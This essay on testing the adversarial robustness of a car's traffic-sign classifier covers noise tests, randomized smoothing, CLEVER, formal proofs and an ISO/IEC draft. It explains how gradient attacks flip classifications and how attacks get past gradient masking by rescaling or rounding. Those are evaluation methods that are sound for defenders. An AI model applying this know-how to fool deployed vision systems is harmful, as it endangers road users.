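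If the evidence on fog stays poor, the system's scope could be narrowed, as Ullrich and colleagues suggest when a system's assumptions don't hold. The sign reader could stop giving readings in fog, which would lower its failure rate on the remaining signs to about 0.18% and make the share of fog almost irrelevant. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 allows a system to achieve robustness by detecting a disturbance and handing over to a person, in which case the tester assesses the detection. Even if the detector missed one foggy image in ten, and the network misread a fifth of those, the failure rate in the valley in November would be about 0.28%. However, the driver would get no reading in fog, when the sign is hardest to see.

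## Why a high pass rate leaves room for adversarial failures

Suppose the carmaker's 10,000 test images match real roads exactly, fog included, the network misreads 40 of them, and the upper bound of 0.52% on its error rate is sound. An attacker who can alter the camera's data may still be able to make the network misread almost every sign. Harmful changes can be extremely rare among all possible changes, but an attacker can search for them instead of waiting for one to occur by chance.

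### A classifier with 10,000 inputs

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Take one that reads a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels and chooses between two labels, 30 and 80. Its score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀ + b

Each x is the brightness of one pixel, each weight w is +1 or −1, and b is a constant. A positive score gives the label 30 and a negative one gives 80. On one photograph of a 30 sign, the score is 1,000ε, where ε is the largest permitted change to a pixel's brightness.

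First, change every pixel at random, by +ε or −ε with equal probability. Most of these changes cancel out. The shift in the score has a standard deviation of

√10,000 · ε = 100ε

To flip the label, the score has to fall by 1,000ε, or ten standard deviations. At least 5,500 of the 10,000 pixels would have to move the wrong way, when about 5,000 normally do. By Hoeffding's inequality,

P(the label flips) ≤ exp(−1,000² / (2 · 10,000)) = e⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²²

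A fleet that films 2 billion such frames a day would wait at least 7 billion years, on average, for the first failure.

An attacker with the same budget lowers each pixel that has a weight of +1 and raises each pixel that has a weight of −1. All 10,000 shifts now lower the score, which falls by 10,000ε to −9,000ε, so the attack succeeds every time. Slightly more than a tenth of the budget would have been enough.

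More precise measurement doesn't resolve this. Multi-level splitting should work well on this classifier, because the score changes steadily as inputs approach failure, and it would give a failure probability of about 10⁻²³. The classifier would easily pass at the critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵ that Tit and colleagues used for photographs. That result would be correct for random noise, but the test doesn't measure robustness to the attack.

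The result depends on the margin, which here is 1,000ε. If the margin were 100ε, random changes would flip the label about 16% of the time, and a short noise test would reveal the problem. At 400ε, they would flip it only about once in 30,000 tries. Photographs with margins between roughly 400ε and 10,000ε therefore pass a modest noise test but fail under every attack.

### The square root of the dimension

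The same reasoning applies to distances in general. The decision boundary is the set of images on which two labels tie, and for a linear classifier it is flat. Let r be the shortest ℓ₂ distance from a photograph to the boundary. In the example, r is the margin divided by the ℓ₂ norm of the weights, 1,000ε / 100 = 10ε.

An attack heads straight for the boundary, while a random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest route. With d inputs, a step of length t in a random direction typically changes the distance to the boundary by only about t/√d. The length needed in a random direction is therefore around

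√d · r

The random changes in the example had a length of 100ε, which is ten times the distance to the nearest failure but only a tenth of the 1,000ε typically needed to reach a failure in a random direction. The value of √d is about 55 for a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels and about 388 for one of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves this relation for linear classifiers and extends it to curved boundaries. For a single random direction, the proof gives only an order of magnitude. With two labels, the length needed lies between about 0.3 and 33 times √d · r with a probability of at least 70%.

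The extension to curved boundaries assumes that the boundary between any two nearby labels is smooth and nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary from either side without crossing it. For a single random direction, that radius must be at least 5d times r, which for the larger photograph is more than 750,000 times the distance to the nearest failure.

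Curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers. The boundaries looked almost flat except where several labels meet. The curvature in these slices met the less strict condition that applies to an attacker who can search a random thousandth of the dimensions. The evidence is weaker for a single random direction.

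They have much better evidence for that restricted attacker. Someone who can search only m randomly chosen dimensions needs a change of length

√(d/m) · r

The measured lengths matched this formula to within 10% on average, across 1,000 images for each of four networks and for values of m down to 1% of d. When m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a change only ten times as long as the smallest one that works, which may still be too faint to notice. In one demonstration, the attack could use only faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" laid over a photograph, and it still changed the label without visibly altering the picture.

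In these formulas, d is the number of ways the input can vary, which need not equal the number of pixels. If a tester varies only the density of fog, the angle of the sun and the horizontal and vertical position of one sticker, d is 4 and √d is 2. With so few dimensions, random sampling may do nearly as well as an attack. The gap between the two is widest when thousands of individual pixels can change.

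### An opponent picks the input

Let F(x + δ) be 1 if the network fails on photograph x after the change δ, and 0 if it doesn't. A noise test and an attack measure different things:

- the noise test estimates the average of F(x + δ), weighted by how probable each δ is;
- the attack looks for the largest value of F(x + δ) among all permitted δ.

In the linear example the average is about 10⁻²³ and the largest value is 1. Both figures are correct.

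Probabilistic robustness is an average over perturbations. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) calls this average an attack success probability, but each "attack" is a random draw from a fixed distribution, whereas a real attacker can inspect the model's weights before choosing a perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the aim as robustness to most perturbations rather than all, which eases the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. This aim is reasonable for sensor noise, but the few perturbations that still cause failures matter when an attacker can search for them.

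The carmaker could try to include attackers in its operational profile. If a is the share of signs that somebody has tampered with, and every such attack succeeds, the overall failure rate is

(1 − a) · 0.4% + a · 100%

This reaches the 1% limit when a is about 0.6%. The calculation is valid, but a is much harder to estimate reliably than the share of fog. The frequency of fog doesn't depend on how well the network handles it, whereas a known weakness attracts attackers. Last year's records may show no attacks only because nobody had published a method yet.

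A single attack may work on many signs. In the linear example, the pattern that flips the classification of one photograph lowers the score of every photograph by 10,000ε, so the attacker needs to compute it only once. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple model with many dimensions in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). A change that pushes one image clearly across the boundary will, with high probability, also flip the classification of another random image with the same label.

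### 2,000 random changes per image

Sutton and colleagues also compared the two kinds of change on real networks. They trained small networks to tell pairs of labels apart, using German traffic signs and two collections of small pictures, and took two ready-made networks for ImageNet. The procedure for each image was as follows:

1. Compute the gradient once and move the image in that direction, trying 256 step lengths, until the label changes. The shortest step that works is the length of the attack.
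2. Apply 2,000 random changes of up to the same length.
3. Repeat with random changes up to 2, 5 and 10 times as long.

An image counted as vulnerable to random changes if even one of the 2,000 changed its classification. The first pair of signs was the 20 km/h speed limit and the end of an overtaking ban for lorries.

| Test images | Read correctly | Of these, attack succeeds | Of those, any of 2,000 random changes succeeds at 2 times the length | At 5 times | At 10 times |
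|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h sign or end of ban | 98.5% | 94.7% | 0% | 32.8% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, median of nine pairs | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 1.4% |

Random changes of the same length as the attack flipped none of the attackable images in the speed-limit pair. When 2,000 random changes to an image cause no failure, the rule of three puts its failure probability under such changes below 0.15% with 95% confidence. Each of these images would therefore pass a noise test with a 1% limit, although the team already knew of a change of the same length that flipped it.

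Even for the images that random changes could cause the network to classify differently, most random changes left the classification the same. At ten times the length of the attack, 83 of the 2,000 random changes altered the classification of one photograph of a cat, and 4 altered that of one photograph of an aeroplane.

The 94.7% is not comparable with the scores on RobustBench, because the attacks were not limited to small changes. For the speed-limit pair, they moved the most affected colour value by an average of 31% of its range, which a person could easily see. The experiment shows how differently attacks and random changes of equal length affect a network, but it doesn't show that faint changes would make the network misclassify 95% of speed-limit signs.

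The numbers also fit the flat-boundary theory only roughly. For a flat boundary at distance r, Sutton and colleagues prove that a random change of length up to L flips the label with probability

P ≤ ½ · (1 − r²/L²)^(n/2)

where n is the number of colour values, 2,700 for these signs. With L = 5r, the limit is about 6 × 10⁻²⁵. In practice, 2,000 tries at five times the length of the attack were enough to flip almost a third of the speed-limit pair's images. The likeliest explanation is that the nearest failures were closer than the attack found, since it searched in only one direction. If they were at a third of the attack's length, a flat boundary would produce roughly one flip in 3,800, and 2,000 tries would flip about 40% of the images. The boundary may also bend. In either case, long random changes revealed a weakness that short ones missed.

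In Sutton and colleagues' model, even small random changes keep flipping labels, however many dimensions there are, if typical images lie right next to the boundary with no gap between the labels. Random noise fails to reveal a network's weakness only if typical images are some distance from the boundary, which good training tends to produce.

### What errors in noise reveal

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) give the best defense of noise tests in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that failures in random noise and failures under attack come from the same underlying problem, and that the failure rate in noise predicts the distance to the nearest adversarial failure.

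Suppose a tester adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Along the shortest route to a flat boundary, the noise then also has standard deviation σ, regardless of the number of dimensions. The network fails when this component exceeds r. If μ is the error rate in noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution,

μ = Φ(−r/σ), so r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

The formula works on the linear example if the noise is strong enough. With random changes of ±10ε instead of ±ε, the label flips about 16% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.16) is about −1, so r is about 10ε, the correct distance. A tester who increased the noise tenfold would have found the weakness without running an attack.

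For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of about 39. A flat boundary would then be at these distances:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

So the error rate helps indicate how far away the nearest failure is, but even a very low rate leaves it close. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion moves the boundary less than three times as far away, and a typical noisy copy is still about 65 times farther away than the boundary. If all colour values mattered equally, an attacker could reach the boundary, at a distance of 0.60, by changing about 40% of them by one brightness step out of 255.

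Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes 1% errors, then used PGD to search for the nearest failure. For most images, the distance to that failure was close to the prediction. The network with adversarial training deviated most, and its failures were further away than predicted. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting the poodle label found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, so the error rate for one wrong label doesn't show how close errors with other labels are.

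They also used a theorem that needs no flat boundary. For any classifier with an error rate of μ in the noise, where μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

of a failure. A flat boundary is the most favourable shape, and any other shape brings failures closer to the typical noisy copy. This makes a noise test good evidence of weakness. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of a failure, whatever the network looks like inside. But the theorem gives no minimum distance, and it applies to noisy copies, not to the original photograph. A small pocket of failures right next to the original can have almost no effect on the error rate.

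Ford and colleagues and Sutton and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest, because they used noise of very different strength. Sutton and colleagues made their random changes 1 to 10 times as long as the attack. In Ford and colleagues' example for small photographs, the noise is 24 times as long as the distance to the failure it reveals. How strong the noise has to be depends on the budget in question. For a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels and a budget of 0.5, which RobustBench uses, a flat boundary lies outside the budget only if the error rate is below these values:

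| Noise σ | Typical length of the noise | Error rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.55 | about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | about 10⁻²³ |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | about 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 2.3% |

The carmaker therefore has to choose between a realistic noise level and an informative one. Noise at σ = 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps, could be realistic for a camera in daylight, but testing with it reveals almost nothing about attacks. Noise at σ = 0.25 is far more informative, but few cameras produce pictures that bad, and networks often misread them. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15, and it still misread 22.5% of test photographs in the same noise. A flat boundary would be more than 0.5 away from an image only if the image's error rate in that noise were below 0.04%, and at least 22% of the photographs must have had a higher error rate than that.

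The relation can also weaken once developers aim for a good result in noise. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, training on noise mainly raised the noise level that a network could withstand, while adversarial training mainly raised the distance to the nearest failure. On handwritten digits, adversarial training made one network better at withstanding small attacks but no better in noise. Sutton and colleagues found that training on strong noise made their networks less accurate and barely reduced their vulnerability to attack. Noise tests are probably most useful as a quick warning. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that later attacks had broken, and none had improved the network's accuracy in noise.

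### "The entire input space"

The draft of Part 3 claims that statistical approaches "can explore the entire input space", but it is unclear what ISO/IEC means by this, even within the region that the chosen noise can reach. It could mean that a sampler is able to produce any permitted input. That is true with a suitable distribution, but it does not make the sampler likely to find a rare failure, just as someone entering random passwords on a bank's website could in principle hit on the right one but is unlikely to.

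Random sampling cannot cover the space of possible images. Mu and Lim estimate that a single handwritten digit, a small grey image, has more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours. A billion samples would cover at most one part in 10¹⁹¹ of them. Random changes also rarely move an image far in the direction of an attack. With 10,000 input dimensions, more than 99.9% of random changes move less than 4% of their own length in that direction, so drawing more samples mostly adds changes that barely move towards the attack.

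Other passages in the draft are more careful. In the introduction, ISO/IEC says that the input space of neural networks is hard to explore exhaustively and that statistical methods allow only a "wide exploration". The subclause on reachability covers whether a system can get into certain states over a sequence of steps. There, ISO/IEC warns that sampling can miss some sequences and that the probability of missing them is hard to assess, a warning that also applies to single images.

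The remark is nearly true for small input spaces. A tester who divides five physical parameters into 20 steps each gets 3.2 million combinations, and a computer can run them all. Even then, a failure could lie between two steps. The committee could correct the sentence to say that statistical methods can draw inputs from any specified part of the space and may miss rare failures there.

### Which claims a pass rate supports

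Suppose the carmaker makes one random change, within the attacker's budget, to each of 10,000 independent photographs, and the network fails on 40. This test supports some claims about robustness but doesn't settle others.

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Under this noise, the failure rate is at most 0.52% | yes, with 95% confidence |
| Changes within the budget exist that make the network fail | yes, the test found them |
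| An ideal attack would succeed on at least 0.30% of signs | yes, with 95% confidence |
| An ideal attack would succeed on at most 1% of signs | no |
| No failure lies within a given distance of a typical photograph | no |
| The failure rate is equally low under stronger noise | no |

The third claim holds because an attacker could always choose the same change that the noise produced. An attack counts as succeeding even if the network would have misread the sign anyway. The test therefore shows that the failure rate under attack is at least 0.30%, but the rate could be as high as 100%.

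To support a maximum, the carmaker needs information about the changes it didn't sample. One source would be a proven limit on how fast the network's scores can change. If the lead of the correct label can shrink by at most K per unit of distance, a photograph with a lead of M has no failure within M/K. In the linear example, K is 100 and M is 1,000ε, which gives exactly 10ε. For deep networks, the provable values of K are often so large that the safe distance is close to zero. One method in the draft's clause on separability uses extreme value statistics to estimate K near a given image, but an estimate from samples can miss the steepest direction for the same reason that a noise test misses the attack.

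Formal proofs for individual photographs would also help, as would a classifier designed so that sampling yields a guarantee. Better evidence that real decision boundaries are nearly flat would make strong noise tests more informative, provided the evidence also covered networks trained to pass such tests.

The carmaker can also limit what an attacker can do. If the camera signs its data cryptographically and the network accepts only signed images, an outsider can no longer adjust thousands of pixel values in transit. Stickers, projected light and dirt remain possible, but they can be varied in far fewer ways, so a test that samples them widely comes closer to covering what an attacker could choose.

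## Can sampling ever bound the worst case?

A noise test of the sign reader can't rule out a rare failure on an image close to a photograph. Random samples can exclude such failures for a different classifier, which the carmaker builds by having the sign reader vote on many noisy copies of each image, a method called randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the exact guarantee for this method, after two other groups had proved weaker ones.

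### A vote over noisy copies

Let f be the sign reader and δ normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ on every colour value. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the label that f is most likely to give to x + δ

If p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, g returns the same label for every image within an ℓ₂ distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This version treats all the other labels as one label. If the runner-up has probability p₂, the radius is σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), which is larger when the remaining votes are split between several labels.

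Ford and colleagues used the same formula to predict how far a photograph is from the nearest failure. For an ordinary network, the prediction relies on a flat decision boundary. For g it is a theorem, and it assumes nothing about f. A small pocket of failures next to the photograph can fool f, which looks at one point, but it contains hardly any of the noisy copies that g polls. The proof compares the cloud of copies before and after an attack:

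1. Around the original photograph, f labels a share p of the cloud "30". The attacker moves the photograph by δ, and the whole cloud moves with it.
2. Nothing else is known about f, so assume that its wrong labels are where they do the most harm, in the places where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original one.
3. For two normal clouds of equal width, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. In the worst case, f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with every wrong label beyond it.
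4. The share of "30" after the move is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 95%, for example, a change of length 0.5 leaves at least 74% of the votes for "30". The attacker needs a change of at least 0.82 to overturn the result. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone can't support a larger radius, because a network with a flat boundary could have produced the same votes.

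### From 100,000 copies to a radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Run 100 noisy copies through f and note the most common label.
2. Run 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from the count, with an error probability of α = 0.001. This is the binomial bound on a failure rate, turned round.
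4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.9. Disagreement shrinks it:

| Copies with a different label | Lower bound on p | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 0.9987 | 1.50 |
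| 5,000 | 0.948 | 0.81 |
| 30,000 | 0.696 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | below 0.5 | none |

More copies help very little at the top of the table. A million unanimous copies would raise the radius from 1.9 to 2.2, and doubling the original 1.9 to 3.8 would take about 500 trillion. Multi-level splitting could estimate such rare disagreement with less computation, but Cohen and colleagues decided against it because it appears to lack a formal guarantee of this kind.

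### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies only to g, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image. A carmaker that certifies g but installs the plain sign reader has no guarantee, so the car has to run the noisy copies too. It can use far fewer of them than certification does. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and the classifier abstained on 12% of the photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker may also be able to force an abstention by moving an image, within the radius, to a point where the vote is nearly tied.

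The radius is an ℓ₂ distance. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a radius of 1.9 covers every change within the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, since the longest such change has an ℓ₂ length of 1.74. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers a shift of only about 1.25 brightness steps in every colour value, though larger images can usually tolerate more noise, which partly compensates. A sticker that turns four white pixels black makes a change with an ℓ₂ length of 3.5, which is outside the radius on either image.

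Certifying robustness under other distance measures requires other kinds of noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists earlier CIFAR-10 results for ℓ₁ distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. At a radius of 1.0, uniform noise certified 59.4% of photographs, compared with 38.8% for the better of two methods that used Laplace noise.

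Each certificate also covers only one photograph. To bound the failure rate across all signs, the carmaker has to sample both noise and signs. Suppose it draws 10,000 photographs at random and tries to certify the correct label for each at a radius of 0.5. It fails on 50, so with 95% confidence, at most 0.63% of signs would not get a certificate. Up to another 0.1% could have a false certificate, because α is 0.001. Even the best attacker, limited to changes of length below 0.5, could therefore make g fail on at most 0.73% of signs. This worst-case bound comes from samples alone and meets the 1% limit, provided the photographs are representative of signs on the road.

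### Accuracy and computing time

Published classifiers are nowhere near that result. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues obtained these figures on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
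| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Stronger noise allows larger radii but also hides the details f needs to recognise the picture. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, so 10,000 would have taken almost 13 days.

Networks trained on clean images classify very noisy ones poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. A later approach puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as f. For the denoiser, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The combined system reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

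Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, traced some of the remaining errors to the denoiser, which misjudges the noise and passes slightly altered images to the classifier. They trained the classifier on the noise patterns that confuse it most after denoising, and report the best certified accuracy to date on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Certification is slow, so test sets are often small, and small differences between results mean little. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, used 250 ImageNet photographs, which gives a standard error of up to 3 percentage points.

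*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports certification nearly ten times as fast and higher certified accuracy. The method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. The paper describes the result as statistically sound, but a carmaker should check how far the guarantee depends on that approximation, which the original theorem does not need.

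### CLEVER and the steepest slope

A tester who wants to keep the original network needs its Lipschitz constant K, the limit on how fast the correct label's lead M can shrink as the photograph changes. Every failure is then at least M/K away from the photograph. K only has to hold near the photograph, where it equals the largest gradient of the lead.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed to estimate that maximum from random points. Their score is called CLEVER, and for the ℓ₂ distance the procedure is as follows:

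1. Pick 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the photograph, compute the length of the gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 batch maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to them. Its cumulative form is G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y below a, so a is the highest value that the distribution allows.
4. Use a as the estimate of K. The score is M/a, or 5 if that is smaller.

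In an invented example, if the lead is 4, the batch maxima reach 9.4 and the fitted end point is 10, the score is 0.4. The choice of curve comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. Its central theorem states that the maxima of large batches can converge to only three types of distribution, of which only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end. The method does not require running an attack, and it ran on ImageNet networks that were far too large for formal proof at the time.

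If the score were a true lower bound, no attack could succeed with a smaller change. Weng and colleagues tested this with Carlini and Wagner's attack. On two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the attack succeeded with a change smaller than the ℓ₂ score on at most 4% of images. On Inception-v3 it did so on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target label, although mostly with changes only slightly smaller than the score. The gap was larger for a simple CIFAR-10 network when the attack targeted the most likely wrong label. The successful changes had an average length of 0.262, while the average score was 0.599.

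### Why an estimated maximum is not a bound

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." He demonstrated this by adding a step that rounds each input to one of 255 levels before it reaches a fragile network. The rounding hardly affects ordinary use, since 8-bit images are already that coarse. But the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero at randomly sampled points and CLEVER treats the network as constant.

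CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump in the staircase with a very steep ramp, which satisfies the theory. If each ramp takes up a trillionth of its step, the chance that any of the 512,000 random points will land on a ramp is only about 0.2% for a small colour photograph, so the tester will almost certainly get an excellent score and no warning of the ramps.

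*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a reply from the method's designers, points out that CLEVER is a tool for testers who can see inside the network. They can spot the rounding step and compute the gradient as if it weren't there. With that correction, reducing the colour depth of the input lowered an ImageNet network's average score for random target labels from 0.36 to 0.26, so the rounding no longer made the network look safer. This solves the rounding problem only for testers who know what to look for, and the corrected score is still an estimate.

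A maximum is hard to bound by sampling because a tiny region can determine it. Suppose the gradient is at most 10 almost everywhere near a photograph but reaches 1,000 in one billionth of the volume. The 512,000 points have a 99.95% chance of missing that region, and the fitted curve would not reveal it. With a lead of 4, the tester would then report a distance of 0.4 when the provable distance is 0.004.

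Sampling works for randomized smoothing because the vote share is an average, so a region with one billionth of the noise's probability can change it by at most one billionth. The noise also limits how quickly the vote share p can change as the input moves. For any network, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Only the top class's lead has to be estimated from samples, and a confidence bound can account for the error in that estimate.

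### Separability and curvature in the draft of Part 3

ISO/IEC describe the extreme value method in the clause "Assessment through separability metrics", as a way to estimate a lower bound on the smallest change that alters a decision. They don't cite CLEVER for it. The reference is to SMART, a framework that Xiong and Zhang published in 2022, and SMART works differently. It runs several attacks, mixes the resulting images with clean ones, and measures how clearly the classes separate, first with the correct labels (S₀) and then with the network's own (S₁). The score is

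1 / (1 + e^−(2 − S₁/S₀))

and a higher score is supposed to mean a more robust network. It is a single figure for a whole dataset, so it gives no distance for any image. The formula also has an odd consequence. A perfect network has S₁ = S₀ and scores 0.73, while one that labels images at random has an S₁ near zero and scores about 0.88. SMART's paper does mention CLEVER as a rival method, so the drafters probably mixed up the two.

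The clause "Robustness assessment through curvature analysis" assumes that realistic inputs lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. The network maps that surface to a surface of outputs, and the clause argues that a simpler, less curved output surface means a more robust network. The linear classifier with 10,000 inputs is a counterexample. Its output is a single score on a straight line, which has no curvature, yet an attack flips its label with little more than a tenth of the budget.

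The ISO/IEC draft advises against the worst misuse of these measures. For both clauses, it says that such methods "should be used to compare robustness of different models and not in isolation". This is only a recommendation, so a carmaker could ignore it and still conform.

Even comparisons can go wrong. In the experiments of Weng and colleagues with random target labels, CLEVER and the attack put the three ImageNet networks in exactly opposite orders:

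| Network | Average CLEVER score (ℓ₂) | Average length of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 |

The attack lengths are close, and a better attack might change their order, so it isn't clear which ranking is right. A carmaker choosing between two sign readers should at least also run an attack on both.

### What formal proof adds

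Formal methods need no samples. Part 2 of the series (ISO/IEC, 2023) lists three possible outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Most proofs are local, like the one for small rotations of a single car photograph. Global proofs, which cover all inputs, are more practical when each input has a meaning, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. Network size is the main obstacle. When Cohen and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019, exact methods had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network computes. Conservative methods, which may fail to prove a true statement, had scaled to larger networks but had not handled ImageNet.

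Some newer networks avoid the problem because their design guarantees a small K. Multiplying the bounds of a network's layers gives a bound on K for the whole network, but if each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, that bound is about a million and the safe distance is too small to be useful. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use layers that never increase distances, so the product stays at 1. They trained such networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million. At a radius of 1, they improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type. The certificate needs no noisy copies and has no error probability. But it covers only ℓ₂ changes around one image, and the carmaker would have to train a new sign reader to get it.

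## What does it show when an attack fails?

A carmaker that can't prove anything about its existing sign-reading network can still attack it. Suppose PGD, the standard gradient attack, makes small changes to 1,000 photographs and changes the network's answer on only 4. A security researcher would suspect that the attack was too weak before concluding that the network is robust, because most published defences that survived their developers' own attacks later failed against better ones.

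The value of the result depends on how often the same attack would fail against a fragile network. Suppose the researcher gives even odds on whether the network is robust or fragile, and the attack exposes a share d of fragile networks. If a robust network always survives, then

P(robust, given that it survived) = 1 / (2 − d)

An attack that exposes 95% of fragile networks raises the probability from 50% to 95%. One that exposes only 30% raises it to 59%.

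A strong attack can find failures that random testing misses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that if a capable attacker can't find any, that is strong evidence that none will occur by chance. The argument only works if the attacker is capable.

### A flat loss in one dimension

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients no longer lead an attack to the failures, although the failures still exist. One input is enough to show how this happens. Let x be a single brightness value between 0 and 1, and let the raw output for 30 exceed the raw output for 80 by

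m(x) = 0.6 − x

The network reads 30 below 0.6 and 80 above it. The photograph, a 30 sign, is at x = 0.5 and the budget is 0.2, so the attack can reach 0.7 and failures begin halfway there. With two labels, the usual loss and its slope are

L = ln(1 + e^(−m)), dL/dx = 1 − p

where p is the probability of the correct label. At the photograph, p is 0.525 and the slope is 0.475. PGD therefore moves right, and with steps of 0.03 it crosses the boundary on the fourth step.

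Multiplying both raw outputs by 10,000 doesn't change the label the network gives any x. But it raises the network's lead at the photograph to 1,000, so 1 − p is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. PGD therefore computes a slope of zero and stays at 0.5, and the network is recorded as having survived. In ordinary double precision, the loss stays flat until x is within about 0.004 of the boundary. A random start would help here, because a quarter of the permitted range lies beyond 0.6, but with thousands of pixels a random start almost never lands on a failure.

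An attack that uses the raw outputs instead of the probabilities gets past the rescaling, because the lead m still falls steadily as x grows. A developer can block that attack too by rounding m to the nearest 0.01. Both losses then change in steps, so their slope is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can still estimate a slope by comparing two points. At x = 0.48 the lead is 0.12 and at x = 0.52 it is 0.08, which gives a slope of −1. The points have to be far enough apart, since the rounded leads at 0.499 and 0.501 are equal.

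The rescaling problem occurs in real networks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a published CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.30% of unaltered photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 79.67% under an improved PGD with the usual loss, and to 40.22% under AutoAttack, their full suite of attacks. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective.

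A carmaker can cause masking unintentionally. The camera's software may compress each picture as a JPEG, and a cheap chip rounds the values inside the network. PGD may then find no adversarial examples for the installed version. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) got past such steps by using a smooth substitute only to compute the gradient, much as CLEVER's designers did. Where a network made random choices, they averaged the gradient over many draws.

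### Defences that fell to better attacks

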